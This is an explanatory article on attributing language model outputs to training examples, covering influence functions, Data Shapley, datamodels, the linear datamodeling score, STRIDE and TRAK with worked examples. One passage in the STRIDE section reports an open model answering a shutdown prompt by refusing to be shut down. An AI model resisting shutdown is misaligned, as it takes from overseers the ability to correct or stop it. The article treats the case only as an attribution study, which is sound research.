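# Attributing language model outputs to individual training examples: TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and other methods

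## What does it mean to credit a training example for a model's output?

Training data attribution gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to something the model does. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled data, to choose what to train on, and to judge whether a surprising answer came from one memorised passage or from many loosely related ones. Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s studied how a fitted model changes when they drop one observation. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the main tool of that work, influence functions, into modern machine learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

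A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. A training example is one stretch of text from the training set. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it, and is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, using the gradient to determine the direction of the adjustment. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly on its own.

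A query is the piece of model behaviour whose sources someone wants to find. For a language model, it usually consists of a prompt and a completion. For example, Grosse and colleagues used the prompt "The first President of the United States was" with the completion "George Washington", and measured the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. An attribution score is a single number for one training example and one query. Most of the literature scores individual examples, but *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that score single tokens, groups of examples or whole domains.

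### Three things a score can estimate

"Contributed" is vague, and attribution methods define it in different ways. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work that the quantity a method targets should be kept separate from the approximation used to estimate it. Three such targets are common.

The leave-one-out effect is the change in the output when someone removes the example and retrains the model. This is the effect most people have in mind, but measuring it takes one training run per example. The influence function measures the rate at which the output changes in response to a tiny change in the example's weight in the training loss. Textual support is a different matter and depends on whether the example states what the model stated. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*,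 call a supporting source corroborative and a source that helped cause the output contributive. A corroborative source need not be in the training data.

A toy model that only counts continuations shows how much these can differ. The probability it gives a word after "the capital of Poland is" equals that word's share of all continuations of the phrase in the training set, and minimising the loss would give the same probability. The training set has four documents, and the query is the completion "Warsaw".

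| Document | Effect of removal | Effect extrapolated from a tiny change in weight | States that Warsaw is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." | 0.167 | 0.111 | yes |
| "It is a myth that the capital of Poland is Warsaw." | 0.167 | 0.111 | no |
| "The capital of Poland is Kraków." | −0.333 | −0.222 | no |
| "Warsaw is Poland's capital city." | 0 | 0 | yes |

With all four documents, the probability of "Warsaw" is 2/3. Removing the plain statement in the top row lowers it to 1/2, a loss of 0.167. If that document has weight w instead of 1, the probability is (1 + w)/(2 + w). The slope of this function at w = 1 is 1/9, so extrapolating linearly to w = 0 predicts a loss of only 0.111. The model only counts the phrase, so the document that denies the fact has exactly the same effect as the one that asserts it, and the last document has no effect even though it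 is correct.

Leave-one-out scores can also miss the influence of repeated examples. Without the Kraków document, the probability of "Warsaw" is 1. Removing either of the two documents behind that answer then changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the pair. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that if data falls into clusters of interchangeable points and every cluster has at least two members, every point's leave-one-out value is exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small classifier, in which only a point alone in its cluster gets a non-zero value. Web text is repetitive, so a leave-one-out score near zero for a language model's training example may mean that the example is irrelevant or that it has many near-duplicates.

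The gap between support and influence also appears in real models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one extra step on a single retrieved text and measured how much the probability of a fact rose. Sentences already known to state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. Sentences picked by the paper's gradient-based score, many of which did not state the fact, raised it by 0.90%. A search of the whole training corpus for the sources of the model's belief that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany ranked a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra first. An extra training step is a different intervention from removal, so these figures are weak evidence about leave-one-out effects, but they show that text can influence a model's output without supporting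 it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the examples containing a given grammatical construction or fact, to check that the models learned it from those examples. Examples with high attribution scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

### Deriving the influence function

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training examples. In the idealised case, training ends at the parameters θ* that minimise J. Now give one example, z_m, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

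J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ)

The minimum moves as ε changes; call it θ*(ε). An ε of −1/N cancels the example's own term in the average and so removes it, while +1/N adds a second copy. Because the gradient is zero at a minimum, the following holds for every small ε:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Differentiate the equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero:

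H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the training loss curves around θ*. Rearranging gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

This step is implicit differentiation. It yields the slope of θ*(ε) without a formula for θ*(ε) itself, which is why nobody has to retrain anything. The chain rule then carries the movement over to any measured output f:

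df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

For a query z_q, let f be the log-probability of the completion. That is minus the query's loss, counted over the completion's tokens only, so the two minus signs cancel:

score(z_m, z_q) = ∇L(z_q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

The score is the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient.

From here on, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the measured output, normally the log-probability of the completion, and that removing the example lowers it. Grosse and colleagues use this convention. Koh and Liang instead measure how extra weight changes the query's loss, so a helpful example gets a negative score. Anyone comparing papers needs to check which convention each one uses first. The predicted effect of removing an example is its score divided by N, the number of training examples, with the sign reversed. Dividing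 by N doesn't change the ranking, because N is the same for every example.

Without the inverse Hessian, the score would only compare two gradients to see whether the example and the query push the parameters the same way. The Hessian accounts for the effect of the other training examples, which Koh and Liang describe as a kind of resistance. Where the loss curves steeply, many other examples hold the parameters in place, so one example's push hardly moves them. The same push moves the minimum a hundred times as far along a direction with curvature 1 as along a direction with curvature 100. Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian on a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, when many of them actually hurt.

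### A worked example

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training set is 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ* = 3. Retraining without the 6 lowers θ* to 1.5.

The influence function uses the gradient of the loss on the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian, which is 1, so dθ*/dε = 3. The derivative is positive because more weight on the 6 pulls the estimate up. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, which gives a predicted shift of −1, to an estimate of 2. The predicted shift is in the right direction but too small.

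The error arises because the prediction accounts for removing the point's gradient but not its share of the curvature. In Koh and Liang's derivation, the matrix to invert is at first H + ε∇²L(z_m, θ*), but they drop the ε term because it vanishes for tiny changes in weight. Keeping this term makes the curvature after removal 1 − 1/3, and dividing the predicted shift of −1 by that gives the exact answer, −1.5. This correction is a single step of Newton's method, which is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, it is only a better approximation.

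The same factor applies to the other two points. The influence function predicts shifts of +0.67 for removing the 1 and +0.33 for removing the 2, and the true shifts are +1 and +0.5. Every prediction is a third too small, but the predictions rank the points correctly. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports the same pattern when whole groups of examples are removed together. The predicted effects are consistently smaller than the actual ones but correlate highly with them, and the Newton correction brings the predictions closer to the actual effects. With a million points, the correction for one point is usually negligible. It stays large if an example supplies most of the curvature in some direction, as the only document about an obscure person might.

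A query adds another source of error. For the query point 5, let the output be f = −½(θ − 5)². The gradient of the query's loss is 3 − 5 = −2, so the score of the 6 is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, and the predicted fall in f on removal is 6/3 = 2. The true fall is 4.125. Even with the exact parameter shift of −1.5, the chain rule would give only 3, because it uses a straight-line approximation to f, which is curved.

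### Why neural networks strain the derivation

All of this assumes that J has a single lowest point, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upwards there in every direction. A large neural network meets none of these conditions. They do hold for the logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on 55,000 images of digits, where they found that predictions closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining.

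Such a network typically has many equally good sets of parameters, spread along valleys in the loss. Along a valley floor the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Retraining also no longer has a single possible result. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the derivation describes small movements around the existing parameters, so it corresponds more closely to continuing training from them than to retraining from random ones. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small convolutional network, but they measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters.

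Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the gradient of J is not zero. If someone then removes an example and continues training, much of the change in the model comes from the additional training rather than the removal. Bae and colleagues reasonably regard this part of the mismatch as a fault of the retraining test, since it obscures what the example did.

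Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards. Suppose a network has one parameter θ, output θ², target 1, and loss ½(θ² − 1)². If training stops at θ = 0.5, the second derivative is 6θ² − 2 = −0.5. The inverse of a negative number is also negative, so along such a direction the formula makes supporting examples look like opposing ones. Koh and Liang fix this with damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, large enough to make all of it positive. This is equivalent to penalising movement of the parameters from their current values, so damping changes the quantity being estimated as well as stabilising the arithmetic. Choosing λ is difficult, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a value badly reduces accuracy.

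The Hessian is also very large, with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take about two million terabytes to store at two bytes each, even before any attempt to invert it.

The usual substitute for the Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix,

G = average over training examples of Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

where Jᵢ records how the network's outputs on example i change with each parameter, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. It keeps the curvature that comes from the loss and discards the curvature that comes from the network's own bending, as if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters near their present values. In the one-parameter case above, the output θ² has slope 2θ = 1 and the loss has curvature 1 in the output, so G = 1 where the true second derivative was −0.5. G never has negative curvature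 as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, and the cross-entropy loss of language models is. It can still have zero curvature in some directions, so practitioners invert G + λI, where I is the identity matrix. G is as large as H, however, and the methods for language models differ mainly in how they compress or approximate it.

Bae and colleagues divided the discrepancy between practical influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Most of it came from the starting point of retraining, the damping term and unfinished training. The errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving for the inverse were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions on neural networks are fairly accurate approximations of a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. This is roughly the effect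 of nudging the trained model towards an example while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. A poor match with retraining is therefore weak evidence of a bug in the computation, but it is still a limitation for anyone who wants to know the effect of retraining.

### One model or the average model

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. "The output without this example" therefore has no single value unless we specify the run.

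For individual examples, this randomness can hide the effect of removal. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained small image classifiers repeatedly with and without each training image and tested whether the effect of removing it could be distinguished from the noise. On 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average p-value was 0.69 when the random starting point varied and 0.49 when only the order of the data did. Few pairs of training and test images showed a clearly detectable effect. The models and data sets were tiny, but there is little reason to expect the effect of one document among hundreds of millions to be easier to detect.

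To take invented but plausible numbers, suppose a query's log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one document lowers it by 0.001 on average. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. This is one reason many evaluations remove large random subsets instead, as the linear datamodeling score does.

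This randomness also affects the computed scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the training data is enough to make scores from influence functions and two other gradient methods, TRAK and TracIn, vary considerably.

A score can therefore concern the average over retrainings or one specific model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difference explicit by splitting the expected squared error of any prediction in two:

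expected error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better attribution method can shrink the squared difference but not the variance, which does not depend on the method. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data removes the variance, and one can then ask how this particular model would have turned out if one example had carried less weight. That question is the relevant one for someone tracing a bad answer from a deployed model. For deciding whether to license a data source for the next training run, the average is more useful, and one can also get it by computing single-model scores for several random seeds.

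Removing a training example can change how much a model's output varies between training runs, as well as its average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and studies how the whole distribution shifts when an example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. The framework also justifies influence functions without requiring the loss to have a single minimum. Under its assumptions, differentiating through a random training run gives the influence function formula in the limit of long training.

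## What can be learned by retraining on many subsets, and at what cost?

The most direct way to measure a counterfactual effect is to change the training set, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This needs no gradients or Hessian and works whether or not training reached a minimum, but the number of training runs required is an obstacle.

### Leave-one-out retraining and subsampled influence

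Training runs on identical data produce different models, so a leave-one-out effect has to be averaged over repeated runs. Estimating it with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example, so a training set of n examples needs about n/σ² runs, as Feldman and Zhang point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, that is about five million runs.

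Their alternative is to train each model on a random subset of the data and use every model to score every example. For a training example i and a test example z, the score is

P(model is correct on z, given that i was in its subset) − P(model is correct on z, given that i was not)

Each probability is estimated as a fraction of the trained models. Each model was trained either with or without any given example i, so it adds evidence about all n examples, and the number of runs no longer grows with n. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 image classifiers on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. By their error bound, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.035.

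The score is the average effect of adding the example to a random 70% of the data, which is not quite the leave-one-out effect. Larger subsets would bring the two closer, but would leave fewer models trained without the example for comparison.

Large effects found this way are real. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a training image the models had memorised raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. When they removed the training images in those pairs and retrained, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Two separate batches of 2,000 models produced about 1,100 pairs per batch, and roughly 82% of each list appeared in the other.

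They also tried retraining only the network's last layer, which was 720 times faster than full retraining. This identified only 38 memorised training images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair way to divide the credit for a model's performance, for instance to pay patients for their medical records. They borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of cooperation. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the subset S. The value of example i is

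φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over all subsets S without i of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Dividing by it gives every subset size the same total weight. Equivalently, add the examples one at a time in a random order, retrain after each addition, and average the improvement that follows when i joins. If V is the log-probability of one completion instead of overall accuracy, φᵢ is an attribution score for that query.

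Ghorbani and Zou require that an example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, that interchangeable examples get equal values, and that values for two performance measures add up when the measures are added. These conditions determine the Shapley value only with a fourth, that the values sum to the total gain from training, though Ghorbani and Zou present the three as sufficient. Without the fourth, the Banzhaf value, which averages an example's contribution over all subsets equally, also qualifies. Feldman and Zhang's score on half-sized subsets is closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value, which they compare it to, because nearly all subsets of a large set contain about half of its examples.

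The exact formula requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples and stop retraining within an order once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full data. One order can still take thousands of training runs. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found mislabelled ones sooner than checking by leave-one-out score. On two of their three models, checking by leave-one-out score did about as well as checking at random.

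Data Shapley can also estimate the value of whole data sources. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to 22 British health centres, where each random ordering of the centres takes at most 22 training runs. Valuing whole sources is more realistic for a language model, whose developers may care more about the value of a licensed archive than of one page in it. Later methods estimate Shapley values within a single training run.

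### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the whole problem as a regression. Each data point in the regression is one trained model. The input is a list of n zeros and ones recording which training examples that model had, and the target is the model's output on the query. For m models trained on subsets S₁ to Sₘ, the weights w and the intercept b minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (b + Σᵢ wᵢ·1[i ∈ Sⱼ] − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

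Here f(Sⱼ) is the measured output, and 1[i ∈ Sⱼ] is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 otherwise. For image classifiers, Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score, which estimates how much the output changes on average when example i is added to a random subset of the chosen size.

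The last term is an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on few training examples. Without the penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 models predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty. If each subset contains half the training data, the output is whether the model is correct, and there is no penalty, the regression reproduces Feldman and Zhang's scores up to a constant factor.

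Ilyas and colleagues trained those 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used the same models for every test image. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 new models trained on each held-out subset.

A harder test is to remove images chosen for their likely effect, since the regression was not fitted to such subsets. For removals of 10 to 1,280 images, predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs. Many predictions were also fragile: for about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images chosen using the weights was enough to make models get the answer wrong. Neural network theory doesn't guarantee that adding up weights should work this well,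 and Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for it beyond the results.

The scores depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose k identical documents state a fact, and the model's output is 1 if its training subset contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Adding a copy then changes the output only if the subset contains none of the others. If each document enters a subset with probability α, each copy's score is (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹.

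| Score of each copy | 2 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Random 70% subsets | 0.30 | 0.00002 |
| Random 50% subsets | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Random 10% subsets | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Scores from small subsets and Shapley values can therefore detect the influence of repeated material that leave-one-out scores miss. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar effect in real images. For one test photograph, models trained on 10% subsets revealed near-duplicates that models trained on 50% subsets did not. They expect larger subsets to work better for an unusual image whose classification depends on two or three training examples, because small subsets rarely contain those examples.

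### The bill for a language model

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) write that accurate datamodels require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. They designed TRAK as a substitute that needs less compute.

The largest model that Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) pretrained for *STRIDE* has 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one training run takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 105 hours on one H100 GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second. A hundred thousand runs, each on half the data, would take over five million GPU-hours, or about 600 years on a single GPU, and this is a very small model by current standards. Its training set also has about 11.4 million examples, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000, so 100,000 runs might not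 be enough.

Retraining on many subsets remains practical for small models, for fine-tuning on a modest data set, or for scoring a few dozen sources instead of millions of documents. A few hundred retrained models can also be used to test scores from other methods.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as such a test. For one query it works as follows:

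1. Compute an attribution score for every training example.
2. Draw m random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the predicted output for that subset.
4. Train a model on each subset and measure its actual output on the query.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements, which is the correlation between their ranks.

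A method's LDS is the average over many queries. A value of 1 means the method ranks every subset correctly, and random scores average 0. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the LDS.

Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores 4, 2, 1 and −3. There are six subsets of size two. The measured outputs below are log-probabilities invented for this example.

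| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | −1.3 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | −1.1 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −1.6 | 3 |
| A, D | 1 | 4 | −1.9 | 4 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | −2.6 | 6 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | −2.4 | 5 |

The predictions put two pairs of neighbouring subsets in the wrong order, so four subsets are each off by one rank. The squared rank differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.886.

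The LDS depends only on the order of the sums, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change it either, because all the subsets have the same size. For example, scores of 14, 12, 11 and 7 would also get 0.886, although they make D look helpful. A high LDS is therefore not evidence that a method correctly separates examples that raise an output from examples that lower it.

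The LDS also assumes that effects add up, which is not true of the duplicated documents discussed earlier. If A and B are two copies of the only source for a fact, and C and D are irrelevant, then five of the six possible pairs contain a copy and produce the same output, and only the pair C, D fails. Scores of 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D correctly identify the relevant documents, but they rank the pair A, B above the four pairs with one copy. Their LDS is therefore only 0.77, and no other four scores do better. A method can lose points for interactions that individual scores cannot express.

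Subset size affects the LDS, as it affects datamodels, so a score computed on random halves of the data is not comparable with one computed on random 30% subsets. Both tests remove a large random share of the data, whereas someone auditing a model usually wants to know the effect of removing a few particular documents.

Finally, differences between training runs cap the attainable score. Let s² be the variance of the average output across subsets and r² the variance between runs on the same subset. Even perfect predictions then have a correlation with single-run outputs of only

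√(s² / (s² + r²))

This is exact for ordinary correlation and roughly right for rank correlation. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.71. If run-to-run variance is nine times larger, it is 0.32. Training ten models per subset and averaging their outputs would raise the 0.32 ceiling to 0.73, but would take ten times as much training compute. An LDS of 0.3 could thus come from a poor method or from a nearly perfect one on a noisy query, and only repeated runs can distinguish these cases.

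### STRIDE: simulating the subsets

STRIDE, which Dagli and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the regression from datamodels but replaces the retrained models with simulations. It starts from one trained language model, whose parameters stay fixed. For each of 1,000 subsets of the training data, it learns a small "steering operator" that shifts the model's predictions. The operator compresses the model's activations at a late layer to 32 numbers and converts those into adjustments to the scores of possible next tokens.

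Each operator is trained to improve predictions on text from its own subset, leave predictions on other text nearly unchanged, and combine additively with the other operators. For a new query, STRIDE applies all 1,000 operators in turn and records how much each one lowers the loss. It then uses a regression with an L1 penalty to find the individual examples that best explain these measurements.

Recovering 11.4 million scores from 1,000 measurements is impossible without further assumptions. Dagli and colleagues rely on a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. If only k of n examples have any effect, and each example belongs to a few randomly chosen subsets, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements are enough. For k = 50 and n = 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617. STRIDE places every example in ten subsets.

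Dagli and colleagues pretrained four models and tested each on 500 queries, using 256 models retrained on random 30% subsets as the ground truth. The table compares STRIDE with AirRep, which learns a text representation for attribution; LoGRA, which uses compressed gradients; and GTE, a general-purpose text embedding that does not use the model.

| Method | LDS, 286M parameters | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours at 1.38B |
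|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116 (extrapolated) |
| LoGRA | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 (extrapolated) |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

The 9.9 hours are on a single H100 GPU. Training the 256 models used to check the result would take about 8,000 GPU-hours at the largest size, by the estimate above.

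STRIDE has the highest LDS at every size, but all the scores are low. A correlation of 0.167 accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the ranks, and comparing texts without using the model scores three-quarters as high in a third of the time. Dagli and colleagues report no noise ceiling, so differences between runs may explain some of the shortfall. On fine-tuned models with half a billion parameters, STRIDE scored higher than AirRep on two data sets (0.243 to 0.226 and 0.161 to 0.151) and lower on two others (0.193 to 0.211 and 0.400 to 0.461). The last comparison used only five subsets, too few to rank methods reliably.

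It is also doubtful how well the operators approximate retraining. The introduction of *STRIDE* describes them as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the procedure uses no retrained models. According to the *STRIDE* project page, each operator is meant to have the same effect as retraining on only its subset. But an operator that improves predictions on a subset while everything else stays fixed seems closer to a little extra training on that subset.

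The published settings also provide little evidence for the score of any single document. Training lasts 10,000 steps, and each step uses two examples from each of eight subsets. At the largest scale, each operator is therefore trained on about 160 of the roughly 114,000 examples in its subset, and at most 1.4% of the training set is used to train the operators.

The sparsity assumption is hard to check from the output. STRIDE typically gives about 55 examples per query a non-zero score, but its penalty is 80% of the level that would set every score to zero, so it would likely give few examples non-zero scores even if influence were spread widely.

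Dagli and colleagues also took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and compared the result with that of a step on random ones. The difference in log-probability per token was close to zero, ranging from −0.0125 to +0.0055. They interpreted negative values as success, though under their formula a negative value means the random examples helped more.

STRIDE did somewhat better when the task was finding leaked test questions. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that included 100 copies of each of several dozen maths problems. Within the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores for each problem, LoGRA found the leaked copy 62% of the time, STRIDE 33%, and the two together 74%, so STRIDE finds some cases that the gradient-based LoGRA misses.

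STRIDE was also used to rank training documents for a response from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Given a prompt about humans trying to shut it down, the model had responded with a refusal to be shut down. The top-ranked document advised federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. Only retraining could show whether that document influenced the response or merely shares a word with it.

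## How does TRAK score training examples?

TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) replaces the trained network with a logistic regression, a much simpler model for which a short formula estimates the effect of removing any one training example. Park and colleagues, who published the method in 2023, usually average its scores over 5 to 100 networks, whereas datamodels need thousands.

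A logistic regression answers a yes-or-no question. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into one number f, and converts f into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Its loss is convex, so the assumptions behind influence functions mostly hold for it. The statistician Daryl Pregibon derived the formula for removal effects in 1981. TRAK has five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output by a linear function of its parameters.
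2. Compress each example's gradient to k numbers by random projection.
3. Apply a simplified version of Pregibon's formula to the compressed gradients.
4. Average over M networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Shrink every score towards zero, so that the small ones vanish.

### The output function

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which is not a yes-or-no question. Park and colleagues make it one by asking only whether the model picks the correct answer. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the output they measure is

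f = log(p/(1 − p))

This quantity is the log-odds of being right. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the ordinary training loss becomes

L = −log p = log(1 + e^(−f))

This is exactly the loss of a logistic regression whose label is always "yes", and nothing has been approximated yet.

The log-odds also suit a linear approximation better than the log-probability does. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, log p flattens out, going from −0.105 to −0.010 to −0.001, while the log-odds keep rising, from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9. Park and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments in which sums of per-example effects approximated log-odds well. They warn against linearising the loss itself, because its curved dependence on f is known and a linear approximation would discard it.

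### Linearising and projecting

Let θ* be the trained parameters and g(z) the gradient of f on example z at θ*. The first step replaces the network's output with

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + g(z)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

The right-hand side equals g(z)ᵀθ plus a term that doesn't depend on θ, so this is a logistic regression whose inputs are the entries of g(z). For a sentence, these inputs are the rates at which the log-odds change with each parameter, rather than the sentence's words. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is the similarity g(z)ᵀg(z′) between two examples, computed after training.

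This regression has as many inputs as the network has parameters, d. The second step shortens each gradient to

φ(z) = Pᵀg(z)

where P is a d × k matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. Park and colleagues mostly used a k between 4,000 and 20,000. They rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem which guarantees that random projections approximately preserve the inner products between a set of vectors. If the gradients stay fixed while gradient descent runs, the outputs depend on them only through these inner products, so the compressed regression should behave like the full one.

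Storing the random projection matrix P takes more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and k = 1,024. The TRAK code therefore generates the matrix's entries as it uses them, without storing them, which made projection over 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks.

### The scoring formula

Stack the compressed gradients of the n training examples as the rows of a matrix Φ. Pregibon's formula takes one Newton step from the trained weights towards the weights without example i. It estimates the resulting fall in the query's output as

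φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the curvature of each example's loss with respect to its output. The leverage hᵢ is the fraction of the curvature along example i's direction that comes from example i itself. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ is the same correction that changed the predicted shift from −1 to the exact −1.5 when the model was a single mean.

TRAK drops both R and the denominator:

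τ(z)ᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Park and colleagues collect the factors 1 − pᵢ in a diagonal matrix Q. The loss log(1 + e^(−f)) has derivative −(1 − p) with respect to f, so multiplying an output's gradient by 1 − p gives the gradient of the loss, up to sign. An example that the model predicts with probability 0.99 has a factor of 0.01 and almost no effect on the parameters, while one predicted with probability 0.5 has a factor of 0.5.

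Like an influence function, the formula multiplies the query's gradient, an inverse curvature matrix and the example's loss gradient. If R were kept, ΦᵀRΦ would be a compressed Gauss-Newton matrix. A positive score again means the example raises the output.

### A small example

Take three training examples with two-dimensional compressed gradients and a query with φ(z) = (1, 1). Then

ΦᵀΦ = [5 1; 1 2] and (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ = (1/9) [2 −1; −1 5]

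with semicolons separating the rows.

| Example | φᵢ | pᵢ | φ(z)ᵀφᵢ | φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.178 |
| C | (−1, −1) | 0.6 | −2 | −0.56 | −0.222 |

Comparing gradients alone ranks A above B. The inverse matrix reverses this order because the training gradients are larger along the first direction, which makes the weights harder to move in that direction. The last factor widens the gap because the model already predicts A well. The three scores add up to zero because the loss gradients of all training examples sum to zero at the minimum.

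If TRAK kept R and the denominator, the scores would be 1.67, 1.67 and −2.29. These are 9 to 38 times as large as the scores without them, and A would tie with B because A accounts for 84% of the curvature along its own direction. TRAK scores are therefore useful for ranking examples but do not predict how far the log-odds would fall.

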